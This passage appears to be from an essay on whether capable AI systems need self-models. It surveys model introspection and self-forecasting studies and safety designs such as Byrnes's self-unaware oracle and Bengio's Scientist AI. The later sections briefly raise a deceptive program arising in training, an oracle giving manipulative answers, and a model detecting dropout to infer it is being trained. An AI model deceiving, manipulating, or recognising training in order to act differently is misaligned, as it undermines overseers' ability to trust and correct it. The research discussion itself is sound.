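The pruning results fit either explanation. Skills could be spread through a network because it runs a single algorithm, or because many separate circuits share the same neurons. The penalty did separate the two families of parity subtasks, but the team had designed them to have nothing in common. Real skills may be more like the composite subtask, with many circuits that depend on shared components. In that case, engineers could remove some abilities easily, but their attempts would damage others.

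### Specialists and general models in mathematics

Mathematics allows a more direct comparison, because specialised and general systems have attempted the same contest. The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six very hard problems each year for students who have not yet started university. In 2024, Google DeepMind tried two specialised systems on that year's problems. AlphaGeometry 2, which handled only geometry, combined a language model with a program that reasons by fixed rules. AlphaProof wrote proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) explain in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* that this design is attractive because a program can learn by trial and error in Lean.

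Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that the two systems solved four of the six problems, scoring 28 out of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. AlphaGeometry 2 solved its problem in 19 seconds, while other problems took up to three days. People first had to translate all six problems into formal language.

General models have since taken over.

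| Date | Result | System | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Olympiad silver | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | Specialised |
| July 2025 | Olympiad gold | Gemini Deep Think | General, with extra mathematical training |
| July 2025 | Olympiad gold | Experimental OpenAI model | General |
| May 2026 | Unit distance conjecture disproved | Internal OpenAI model | General |
| July 2026 | Cycle double cover conjecture proved | GPT-5.6 Sol | General |
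| September 2026 | Navier–Stokes problem solved | Internal OpenAI model | Probably general |
| October 2026 | Results on 372 open problems | Internal OpenAI model | Probably general |
| November 2026 | Riemann hypothesis proved | Claude, with a mathematician | General |

DeepMind's 2025 entry was a version of Gemini, its general language model. It read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, and solved five of the six within the students' time limit of four and a half hours. But the team had given it specialist preparation. According to Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, this included additional training on problem solving and theorem proving, a collection of good solutions to consult, and some hints about Olympiad problems. Its abilities still extended beyond mathematics. Lin and Cheng (2025),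 in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*, report that an advanced version of the same model reached gold-medal level in programming two months later.

An OpenAI model also solved five of the six problems that year. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, who credited general-purpose reinforcement learning and extra computation while the model worked on the problems, rather than "narrow, task-specific methodology".

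The clearest statement that a general-purpose model produced a research result comes from OpenAI (2026) and concerns the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Paul Erdős conjectured in 1946 that, roughly speaking, no arrangement could have many more such pairs than a square grid. OpenAI announced that a new general-purpose reasoning model had found better arrangements, and said it had not trained the model specifically for mathematics, aimed it at this problem or surrounded it with software for searching through proof strategies. Howlett (2026) reports in *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* that, two months later, GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which is about networks of points and lines. OpenAI released that language model to the public the same week.

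OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that the standard equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time. According to OpenAI's account, quoted by Willison (2026) in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, its staff set a model to work on every open Millennium Prize problem and a few others, and the model solved this one in about 88 hours. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who were working on related problems, had also relied heavily on general models.

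*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that a month later, the same model produced results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* refers to it only as an "internal frontier model". That phrase normally means a company's most advanced general model, and OpenAI plans to release this one and to keep testing such models on other sciences. In November, Alpöge and Anthropic's general model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

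### Did the general models win because they were general?

General models now lead in mathematics, but this record isn't a controlled experiment. Companies had commercial reasons to put their money and computing power into general models. A fair test would compare them with a specialist trained on mathematics alone with the same resources. Without that comparison, we can't rule out that the general models lead because they were larger or better trained. It is similarly hard to tell from factor analyses of benchmarks whether scores are related because the abilities have something in common or because of what developers choose to fund.

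The unit distance proof gives one reason to think that some breadth matters. The problem is about points in a plane, but the proof uses advanced ideas from algebraic number theory, which studies extensions of the ordinary whole numbers. A system like AlphaGeometry, which works only with diagrams of points, lines and circles, could not have represented that proof. AlphaProof could have, because Lean can express most of mathematics. So the example supports the value of breadth *within* mathematics. As in the parity experiment, the helpful extra knowledge was part of the answer, and there is no sign that the model also needed knowledge from outside mathematics.

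Another reason is that mathematicians write in ordinary language. AlphaProof needed far more practice problems than people had written in Lean, so DeepMind adapted Gemini to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. AlphaProof therefore depended on a broad system for its training problems, even though it worked only in Lean.

Mathematicians also still use narrow programs. Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as about 17 million lines of code, far more than anyone could read carefully. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes the Lean community's announcement that it had full confidence in the proof. Lean's checker follows fixed rules, learns nothing and can't come up with a proof idea, but it checks long formal proofs far more reliably than people do. Breadth seems to help more with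 finding proofs than with checking them.

Protein structure prediction suggests that mathematics may not be typical of hard domains. A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a particular shape, and biologists spent decades trying to predict the shape from the chain. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won the main international contest in 2020 by a wide margin. It learned from known protein structures and databases of protein sequences, and needed no general text. Biologists had already collected the right data, and the form of the question never changes. So a problem can be scientifically important and difficult and still suit a specialist system. There is no comparable database for open-ended work, such as deciding which protein is worth studying.

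### Narrow in use and narrow in training

The word "narrow" can describe what a system does or what it learned from, and systems are often narrow in only one of these respects. Stockfish's network is narrow in both, because it learned from chess positions and evaluates only chess positions. AlphaFold 2 is also narrow in both. AlphaGeometry 2 is too, because DeepMind trained its language model from scratch on artificially generated geometry. The Python specialist cut from Llama is narrow only in its intended use, as is a general model that somebody uses only for proving theorems.

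This difference matters for self-models because a system needs a source of information about itself. Artificial geometry problems contain no information about language models, the companies that train them or the tests they undergo, so a system that learned only from such problems can't know that it is an AI unless its designers put that fact in. A general model's training text contains a great deal about AI. The model might fail to recognise that this information applies to itself, but restricting it to theorems or Python afterwards doesn't remove that information.

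Howlett reports that OpenAI's prompt for the cycle double cover proof encouraged GPT-5.6 Sol not to give up. Nobody could encourage Stockfish, but a model trained on human writing has learned from many accounts of people who kept trying and succeeded. This shows how much besides mathematics a general model can bring to a mathematical problem, though it doesn't show that GPT-5.6 Sol has an accurate model of itself.

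A narrowly trained system can still have a basic self-model. A self-driving car has to track its own position and speed, even if it learned only from driving data. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program whose learning method AlphaProof borrowed, learned chess by playing against itself. It evaluates a position by estimating how the game will end if a player like itself continues from there, so the evaluation contains a little information about its own ability. Narrow training can usually prevent more advanced self-knowledge, such as the information that the system is an AI.

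AI's recent successes in mathematics are therefore poor examples of high ability without self-knowledge. Anyone who adds the Riemann hypothesis to the list that begins with Deep Blue is citing a system that learned from a vast range of human writing. Older theorem provers, chess engines and AlphaFold still belong on that list. To keep a general model's mathematical ability without its information about itself, designers would have to change its training data or find and remove the information afterwards.

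## What today's broad AI systems show directly

Large language models are a better test of the open-world claim than chess engines, because they come close to meeting its condition. People give them tasks that nobody listed in advance. When a model works as an agent, running commands on a computer, its outputs change the files it reads next, so it is part of the world it reasons about. Models still fail at some long or unfamiliar tasks, so a defender of the claim could argue that they don't fully meet the condition. But if a system this broad lacked a self-model of some grade, or had a false one, that would be evidence against the claim for that grade.

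Asking a language model about itself is a poor way to find out whether it has a self-model. Language models learn from text in which people describe their own thoughts, and from a lot of text about AI. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) reports that an open model called OLMo described itself in three incompatible ways, depending on how the request was framed. In one reply, it described itself as a program without human consciousness. When asked for the diary of a fictional AI, it wrote like a human diarist. The paper argues that if imitating diaries explains the diary entry, then imitating transcripts of AI assistants can explain the first reply, and neither requires a self-model.

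A little training text can also change what a model says it is. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, trained versions of five open models to give different answers to what "I" refers to, using 1,200 short dialogues for each answer. Before training, the models judged an identical copy to be themselves in fewer than 1% of responses. Versions trained to identify with their file of parameters did so in 70% of responses, and versions trained to identify with a single running process never did. Researchers therefore prefer tests in which the right answer depends on a fact about the model that it could not have read.

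### Predicting one's own answers

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Inward*, tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. For example, they asked what the second letter of the model's answer would be if it were asked to continue the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji". They checked the prediction by giving the model the list in a separate conversation. They did not let the models write out any reasoning before answering.

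At first the models were bad at this, doing about as well as if they had always guessed the most common answer. The team then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, which raised GPT-4o's accuracy on new sets of questions from 32.6% to 49.4%. They also trained GPT-4o on the same kind of examples from Llama 70B, and Llama 70B on examples from GPT-4o.

| Model whose behaviour is predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model's predictions |
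|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

Llama predicted its own behaviour better than GPT-4o did, even though GPT-4o was the more capable model. More examples didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%. In another experiment, training on Claude's answers changed GPT-4o's behaviour, and GPT-4o was not told about the change. Its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

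Binder and colleagues suspect that the models simulate themselves. A model asked for the second letter of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount" might internally produce "Fuji" and then read off the "u". It would then need no stored description of its habits, because it would start the task and report on the result, much as you can find out how you would answer a question by silently answering it. That gives a model some information about itself, but only about short answers. The trained models could not predict the name of the main character in a story they would write, and they did not consistently improve on other tests of self-knowledge.

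The advantage may also have a more ordinary explanation. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that models trained on different data may differ in ways that make each a better predictor of itself, which would not require introspection.

*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison without special training and on more varied tasks. Models had to predict, for example, a particular word of their next reply, or which side they would take in an ethical dilemma after reasoning about it at length. On average, they predicted themselves better than other models predicted them, a difference that chance would produce only about 2% of the time. But a model that was good at one task was often mediocre at another.

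In the Second Chance Game, from *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025), a model sees a question it has answered before, is told that its answer was wrong, and has to choose a different one. It can't see the earlier answer, so it can avoid repeating it only by working out what it would have said. Ackerman compared how often models changed their answers after this message and after a neutral one saying that the response had been lost. Many models changed their answers more often when told they were wrong, but even the best achieved only about half of the possible improvement. For three OpenAI models, Ackerman could rule out simpler strategies, such as picking an implausible option, on both sets of questions.

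### Detecting a planted thought

Anthropic took a more direct approach in experiments first published in 2025. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) altered a model's *activations*, the numbers its layers pass to one another. To find the pattern for a concept such as "dust", Lindsey recorded the model's activations in response to a question about dust and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then added this pattern to the model's activations while asking whether it detected an injected thought.

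At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time, and it reported the injection before the word for the concept appeared in its answer. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. Models with only the first stage of training, on general text, did no better than chance.

A second experiment tested the most basic grade of self-model, which separates a system's own actions from other events. Lindsey inserted an unrelated word, "bread", into the model's side of a conversation and then asked about it. The model usually called the word an accident. When Lindsey also injected the pattern for bread into the activations that came before the word, the model tended to accept the word as intended. So the model apparently checked the word against what it had been about to output, and not just whether it fitted the conversation.

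Later work has narrowed how the first experiment can be interpreted. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, reproduced it in large open models and found that the models could often detect an injection without being able to identify it. Their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple".

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested whether the models were detecting interference with their activations or only that something was odd. They added trials that left the activations alone but used a prompt telling the model it was obsessed with some topic. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's result, often classed these trials as injections too. They could not tell them from real injections even when the researchers offered "manipulated text" as a separate answer. This suggests that the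 models were detecting something real, but not interference with their activations specifically.

In November 2026, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues showed in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* that such a success may require little. They gave an OLMo model nine sentences, disturbed its activations on one of them and asked the model which one. The fully pretrained model was right 89.6% of the time, while guessing would be right 11.1% of the time. But a *probe*, a simple statistical classifier that reads the activations from outside the model, could already find the disturbed sentence 98.3% of the time very early in training, when the model's own answers were no better than guesses. Even before training, when the network's connections were random, the probe was right 37.2% of the time.

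If a self-model is any information inside a system about that system, then a random network has one, because it contains information about what somebody has just done to it. A random network can't reason about anything, so we learn almost nothing about reasoning from the claim that it requires a self-model in this sense. Defenders of the claim should require that the system can *use* the information.

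### Forecasting success

A model's knowledge of its own abilities is easier to test, because researchers can ask it how likely it is to succeed at a task and then let it try. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) did this with 1,140 programming tasks in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* Every model they tested was overconfident, but most were better than chance at telling the tasks they could do from those they couldn't.

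These two findings are compatible. Suppose a model can solve half of a set of tasks, and it predicts a 90% chance of success on each task it can solve and 80% on each task it can't. Its average forecast is 85%, which is 35 points too high, but it still ranks all the tasks it can solve above the rest.

Overconfidence still hurts models' results when they choose which tasks to accept. Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine contracts that paid $1 for a solved task and charged $1 for a failed one. The models could solve about half of the tasks, so accepting everything would earn nothing on average, while accepting only the tasks they could solve would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures to decline more contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and made almost nothing. The models' decisions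 were roughly rational given their forecasts, so their poor results came from the overconfident forecasts.

Experience within a task didn't reliably help either. When models gave a new forecast after each step of longer software problems, all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went.

A model might forecast its own accuracy better than chance just by recognising which questions are hard for anyone. Ackerman's other test, the Delegate Game, is designed to separate that from judgement about the model itself. The model either answers a question or passes it to a teammate whose record it has seen, aiming for the most correct answers as a team. After allowing for visible signs of difficulty such as length and subject, Ackerman found that many models tended to keep the questions they had previously got right, but the correlation was never above 0.3. The model's earlier uncertainty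 between the possible answers, where available, was a better predictor of whether it delegated, with a correlation of nearly 0.5 for the best model. Of the models tested, only Sonnet 3.5 ever delegated well enough for the team to beat its better member.

More recent models have the same fault. *Blind Spots* (October 2026) asked models to forecast their success at command-line tasks. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38. Both models' forecasts were even less accurate on a harder set of tasks.

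### Does self-knowledge improve with capability?

The answer depends on the test.

| Study | What a model has to get right about itself | Are more capable models better at it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ackerman | Whether it would answer correctly, and what it would answer | Newer models generally are, but they remain weak |
| Lindsey | Which concept somebody has injected | The two most capable models did best, with no clear trend among the rest |
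| Barkan and colleagues | Whether it will solve a programming task | Only within the Claude family |
| Naphade and colleagues | Its own later words and choices | No clear trend |
| *Blind Spots* | Whether it will complete a command-line task | The smaller models were more overconfident |

In these studies, self-knowledge improves with capability in some respects, but slowly and unevenly. In Naphade and colleagues' test of predicting particular words, for example, Llama 3.3 70B scored 60% and the newer Gemini 3 Flash Preview only 43%. None of the studies covers the strongest models of late 2026, so the trend could be clearer now.

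### What a false self-description refutes

Lindsey notes that models sometimes misdescribe the mechanisms they use to calculate. In earlier research at Anthropic, a Claude model correctly added 36 and 59, but when asked how, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. The network had actually used one set of calculations to estimate the sum and another to work out its last digit.

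Like the people in the choice-blindness experiments, the model can reason about many things despite being wrong about its own method. This refutes the claim that a broad reasoner needs an accurate model of its own workings.

A defender might answer that a language model contains an accurate description of how it adds but does not express it. Models can fail to express other information they contain. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) describes a small language model trained only on Classical Chinese. Its internal uncertainty distinguished real history from invented history, yet it used phrases such as "I do not know" less often for unfamiliar questions than for familiar ones, following the conventions of its training text. An inaccurate report therefore does not prove that the information is missing. But nobody has found a hidden, accurate description of how a language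 model adds, and the defender would have to explain how such a description helps the model add.

The evidence about knowledge of one's own abilities is less decisive. The models' forecasts are often badly wrong, which counts against the claim that broad reasoning requires *well-calibrated* forecasts. The contracts suggest in reply that poor self-knowledge is part of what still holds these systems back, so they don't yet fully meet the claim's condition. This may be partly right. However, Barkan and colleagues found that newer and larger GPT and Llama models could do more tasks but were generally no better at telling which ones they could do. General ability can evidently improve a good deal without better self-knowledge.

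These findings don't refute the claim that a broad reasoner needs *some* self-model, because most of the models studied had at least a weak one by some measure.

Finding self-models in capable systems doesn't establish the claim either, even where self-modeling and capability increase together. Taller children tend to read better than shorter ones because they are older, and reading doesn't require height. Capability and self-knowledge could likewise have a common cause. Training a model on more text makes it more capable and also gives it more information about what AI models are and where they fail. Later training that turns the model into an assistant may also increase both. Bennett's theorem does establish that some tasks require a self-model, but only one of the most basic grade.

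### A broad model that has never read about AI

An experiment could test whether open-ended work requires a self-model or whether the two merely share a cause. Engineers would train two large models in the same way, except that one would never see any text about AI. They would have to make that model a useful assistant without telling it that it was one. They would give both models the same open-ended work and test both for self-models. The tests would use games and injections because the filtered model would lack the words to describe itself as an AI.

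If the filtered model did the work equally well and had no self-model of some grade, the open-world claim would be false for that grade. If it did equally well but had developed the self-model anyway, that would suggest that the work itself tends to produce one. If it did worse, that might only be because the engineers had also removed useful facts about computing. To measure how much such a gap hurts performance by itself, they would need a third model, with an equal amount of text on an unrelated subject removed from its training data.

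Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did something close to the first half in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) on about 550 billion *tokens* (words or pieces of words). For one model, they first used a list of AI-related terms to flag documents, and replaced every flagged document, about 9% of the main training text, with other text. After identical further training, the filtered model averaged 0.48 on seven standard benchmarks and the unfiltered one 0.49. The largest gap was on a test about the letters in words, where the filtered model scored 0.28 and the unfiltered one 0.33.

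That loss is small given that the filter removed most discussion of AI, but it doesn't settle the question. The benchmarks contain short questions on mathematics, science and general knowledge, not open-ended work. The filter left in basic knowledge about AI, and the later training used conversations with an assistant. Tice and colleagues were studying whether stories about badly behaved AI make models behave badly, so they measured the models' choices in ethical scenarios, not their self-knowledge.

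Historical text provides a more thorough filter. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) present a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1931, when digital computers did not yet exist. They compared it with a "modern twin" of the same design, trained on web data with the same amount of computation. The two performed similarly on core tests of language and number. The model trained on older text did worse overall, but excluding questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap.

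Some of the remaining gap has nothing to do with AI. Scanning errors had garbled many of the old books, and in a separate test Levine and colleagues found that learning from uncorrected scans was only 30% as efficient as learning from clean transcriptions. The twins' training text also differs in everything else people have written about since 1930, from antibiotics to the United Nations. The filter let through some later text, since the model had some information about the Second World War. The conversational version also learned partly from the judgements of a modern Claude model, which may have passed on some of an AI assistant's habits.

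Talkie is also far from general in the sense that matters here. Given examples of Python, it can write one-line programs or make small changes to programs it has just seen. The other historical models listed in *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) are smaller, with 340 million to about 7 billion parameters.

Nobody appears to have run the full experiment, but part of it would be easy. According to talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, the developers have published both twins for controlled comparisons, so anybody could try the Delegate Game or an injection test on the pair. A model trained on text up to 1930 might well have a false self-model, since almost everyone who writes "I" in that text is a person. The experiment would be more informative with a broadly capable model, and Levine and colleagues estimate that enough historical text survives to train one at about the level of the original ChatGPT.

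## What this means for building capable systems that do not know themselves

A designer can leave the self-model out of a system without settling the open-world claim. A company that needs protein structures only has to find out whether predicting them requires a self-model. That is a job claim, and it is independent of the open-world claim. Even if all open-ended reasoning requires a self-model, the company's predictor can work without one, because it does no open-ended reasoning. And if somebody built a general reasoner without a self-model, particular jobs might still require one. For example, a program that schedules repairs in a data centre, including repairs to the computer it runs on, has to plan around its own interruptions.

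Designers can also change the system's job. If part of the work requires it to keep track of its own mistakes, they may be able to give that part to a technician or a separate program.

### Five jobs

Three questions help to work out which grades of self-model a job needs:

- Are the tasks fixed in advance? If not, the system may have to judge which of them it can do.
- Do its outputs change its later inputs? The forum post *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions* (2019) calls this an *interactive environment*. In such an environment, a system may need to distinguish its own effects from other events.
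- Does success depend on the solver's own state, such as whether its computer is running, what is in its memory or how often it is wrong?

Even when the answers suggest that a system needs a self-model, the rest of the record may already contain the necessary information, as it does in chess.

The task of a prover that works in the formal language Lean is always to find a proof that the checker accepts. Its outputs change its inputs, because each step changes what it still has to prove, but the remaining goals contain everything that matters for the next step, whoever took the earlier ones. Engineers can use a time limit to stop it from pursuing hopeless ideas. So the job needs no self-model, though a prover that learns by trial and error will have the most basic grade of one anyway.

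A protein-structure predictor is simpler still. It receives a sequence and returns a shape, and its answer doesn't affect which sequence it receives next. The nearest thing to self-knowledge is the confidence score that AlphaFold 2 gives for each part of a structure. Biologists can use the score to see which parts of a prediction not to rely on, which makes the system more useful, but a predictor could produce the same shapes without it.

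A chip-layout optimiser places the parts of a circuit so that the wires are short and the chip doesn't overheat. Each placement limits where the next part can go, but the unfinished layout is a complete record of the earlier choices. The job is the same even if the optimiser is laying out the processor that its successor will run on, because the score depends on wire length and heat.

A laboratory planner is different in all three respects. Nobody can list its experiments in advance, its orders affect the samples it later measures, and those orders fail if somebody switches off its computer. It therefore needs information about which machine sends its orders and how reliable those orders are. It also needs information about which events it caused, unless the technicians' log already contains it. *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* concedes in a footnote that a system like this, which acts in the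 world, would immediately start modelling itself and adjusting its behaviour to the model.

A designer could reduce these needs by splitting the job. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that probabilistic predictions are enough for designing good experiments, without a system that pursues goals. The system would estimate what each possible experiment might reveal, and people would choose and run one. If the system shut down overnight, it would no longer ruin a reaction, because technicians would be controlling the heater. But the work would go more slowly, and people would have to notice when the advice was bad.

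A general research assistant needs the most self-knowledge. People might ask it to check a proof, find a bug and estimate how long an analysis will take it, and that estimate depends partly on its own abilities. To say whether it will remember the conversation tomorrow, it has to apply facts about AI systems to itself. It doesn't need an accurate account of how it works, since language models already do a wide range of work while describing incorrectly how they add numbers.

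| Job | Are the tasks fixed? | Do outputs change later inputs? | Does success depend on the solver's own state? | Self-model the job needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prover in a formal language | Yes | Yes, but the remaining goals record all that matters | Only through its time limit | None |
| Protein-structure predictor | Yes | No | No | None, though a confidence score helps |
| Chip-layout optimiser | Yes | Yes, but the layout records all that matters | No | None |
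| Laboratory planner | No | Yes | Yes | Which events it caused, which machine sends its orders, and how reliable they are |
| General research assistant | No | Yes | Yes | The same, plus what it can do across many subjects and, for some questions, that it is an AI system |

The first three rows are the best supported, because older theorem provers and AlphaFold 2 did such work without knowing what they were. The last two rest on reasoning about what the jobs require, since nobody appears to have compared versions of the same planner or assistant with and without a self-model.

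Difficulty doesn't explain the pattern, since a prover may attempt problems far harder than any in a routine laboratory. A job that needs no self-model may still be easiest to do with a system that has one, because the strongest mathematical systems now come from broad training, which includes a great deal of information about AI.

### A world model with no "me"

In *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes proposed a system whose knowledge would be as broad as the research assistant's but would include nothing about itself as itself. His example is a system that runs on a supercomputer in Mexico and reads the news. Its world model may include that supercomputer and the AI project that uses it, but the system won't conclude that it is that project, because nothing in its model has a special label such as "me" or "my actions". Byrnes argues that you can't get a first-person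 perspective from any amount of third-person information, and he compares this to David Hume's point that you can't work out what ought to be from what is.

In the comments, Byrnes sketched how engineers might build such a system, though he said the example wasn't realistic. They would start with a vast collection of world models, none of which has an entry for "me". A simple controller would test each one on videos and documents, give more weight to those that predicted the data well, and finally output the best one. Byrnes also hoped that engineers could label some variables as information about the world and others as information about the system, and prove that the two never mix.

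The most serious objection was that "we have no idea how to do this". The commenter who raised it accepted that a self-unaware oracle would probably be safe, but doubted that Byrnes's examples were self-unaware. One was a future descendant of GPT-2. Another was an algorithm like the one in the human brain, and people are obviously aware of themselves. The third was an ideal reasoner that searches for the program that best predicts everything on the internet. Byrnes conceded that he was wrong about this one, because the program it finds might contain a self-model even if the search doesn't.

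His sketch has a similar weakness. A rich world model without the label "me" could still contain the same information in another form, such as an entry for the computer whose outputs always match the system's own.

Another commenter pointed out that the system would read what people wrote about it, and wondered whether this might make it self-aware. Byrnes answered that it would understand these discussions as facts about a project somewhere in the world. He said it could not think that people might be talking about *it*, because its model would contain nothing for the word to refer to. He was still trying to understand how to program this separation, and whether a powerful system could have it.

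Byrnes's post considers a harder version of the problem. Suppose the oracle has supplied a cure for cancer and the newspapers have reported it. The oracle's users then ask for the most likely scenario in which somebody cures Alzheimer's disease. The answer might be that scientists in Mexico ask their oracle, so the system has to predict what that oracle will tell them. If it mistakenly models the oracle as manipulative, its own answer could be manipulative too. Byrnes thought this mistake extremely unlikely, but suggested asking for a cure discovered by people with no access to AI oracles. That may work for medicine, but it is less useful for questions about a world the oracle has already changed, such as what share prices will be next year.

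A third commenter thought the safest approach would be to give the system only data that it had not influenced, but doubted that anyone could do so. The commenter had worked at a company that removed personal details from its customer data to meet European legal standards, then found that it could still narrow down any customer's identity to about three people. Byrnes replied that he didn't intend to clean the data. To connect its decisions with the world, a system needs information about both its own processing and the consequences of that processing, and he wanted to withhold the information about its processing.

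In August 2019, *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions* called it "utterly impossible" to keep a system from learning what AI is and how people use it. Its author also had not found a way to define self-unawareness precisely. The claim of impossibility now looks too strong. The developers of talkie, a model trained on text from before 1931, came close to keeping that knowledge out, but they had to give up nearly a century of other knowledge to do so.

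Even a model that has never read about AI might pick up clues about its situation. Engineers often switch off random parts of a network during training, a technique called dropout. Researchers at LawZero, a nonprofit that works on safe AI, have discussed the possibility that a model could detect dropout and infer that it is being trained.

### Byrnes's change of mind

In *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* (2021), Byrnes wrote that his "first and biggest mistake" had been to use the term "self-awareness". He now imagined a predictor that receives a record of its own internal activity and has to predict that too. Such a system might have a detailed self-model, but it could treat the record as just more data. He thought the danger begins when a program takes a step *because of* the effect it is likely to have outside the program, for example on whoever reads the output. He called this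 "4th-wall-breaking" processing, by analogy with an actor addressing the audience.

Byrnes was slightly optimistic that a system trained only to predict would not start doing this, because a small step in that direction would not improve its predictions. A commenter objected that training might still produce a deceptive program if that were the simplest program that did well.

He had also come to believe that general AI would probably need reinforcement learning as well as prediction. His 2019 post had ruled out reinforcement learning because it gives a system's own actions a special place in its model. *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*, an interview with Byrnes, reports that he expects the real threat to come from brain-like systems that use reinforcement learning, not from language models. If he is right, designers can't rely on self-ignorance in the systems that worry him most.

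### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues at LawZero want to build a system that has information but no goals. Their proposed *Scientist AI* would estimate how likely statements are to be true. Its training data distinguishes facts from claims, so "the Earth is flat" becomes a statement that a certain website published that claim in a certain year. The system is meant to explain what people write without imitating them. Its training never depends on how its answers affect the world.

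The design's assumptions about self-knowledge have changed. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested that the system could make predictions as if it did not exist or did not affect the rest of the world, which resembles Byrnes's advice to ask about people without AI oracles. The latest version, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), treats the predictor as part of the world and requires it to predict the effects of its own answers. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues explain that a predictor that ignored those effects would make systematic errors.

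Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of failing if nobody publishes a forecast. Each percentage point in a published forecast adds half a point to that chance, because some depositors withdraw their money. If the predictor ignores its own influence and publishes 10%, the true chance rises to 15%. The only forecast *q* that will be right after publication is the one for which *q* = 10% + *q*/2, which is 20%. Bengio and colleagues write the general condition like this:

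*q* = Q(*y* | *x*, do(released answer = *q*))

Here Q is the predictor's probability for the statement *y* given the information *x*. The "do" means somebody sets the released answer to *q*, whatever the predictor would otherwise have output.

Sometimes more than one forecast meets this condition. If depositors stay calm at any forecast below 50% and panic at anything higher, forecasts of 10% and 90% might both come true. Whoever picks between them helps decide whether the bank survives. Bengio and colleagues assign that choice to separate code rather than to the predictor. The code follows explicit rules that people can check, such as preferring the forecast with the lower predicted risk of harm.

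The predictor therefore needs information about its place in the world, but only in the third person. It must work out what follows when a certain system releases a certain answer. It doesn't have to recognise that system as itself, because the question already specifies whose answer it is, much as engineers could print "B12" on the laboratory planner's orders. The predictor keeps no memory between questions, so the question must include anything it needs to know about its earlier answers. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to ensure accurate answers to questions about the consequences of a given output.

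The case for the design's safety rests on how engineers train it. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it would raise the risk of some specified harm above a set limit, even with a safeguard that withholds risky answers. They prove that

chance of training a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

Untrained predictors can be grouped by how far their answers are from the ideal ones. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and *C* is the most by which training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

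These numbers are illustrative, and nobody can directly calculate the real ones. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is tiny because serious harm would require a predictor to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. They expect *C* to be small because nothing in the training favours predictors that cause harm. Both arguments are plausible, but the theorem's usefulness depends on these two assumptions.

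Bengio's team and Byrnes, in his 2021 writing, broadly agree that a predictor can safely have some information about itself as long as it does not choose its outputs for their effects. This safeguard differs from the one in Byrnes's 2019 post, and a designer could use it even for jobs that require a self-model.

### What each position advises

Anyone who accepts the scope reply should expect that a capable system can do without self-knowledge in a closed domain, and that this becomes harder to maintain as the domain opens. The practical advice is to keep the domain as closed as the job allows. In a laboratory, this might mean giving the planner a fixed menu of experiments, with technicians to run them and record anything that goes wrong. Letting the planner control the heater, run experiments overnight or invent new procedures would make it more useful, but each change is also another reason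 for it to have a self-model.

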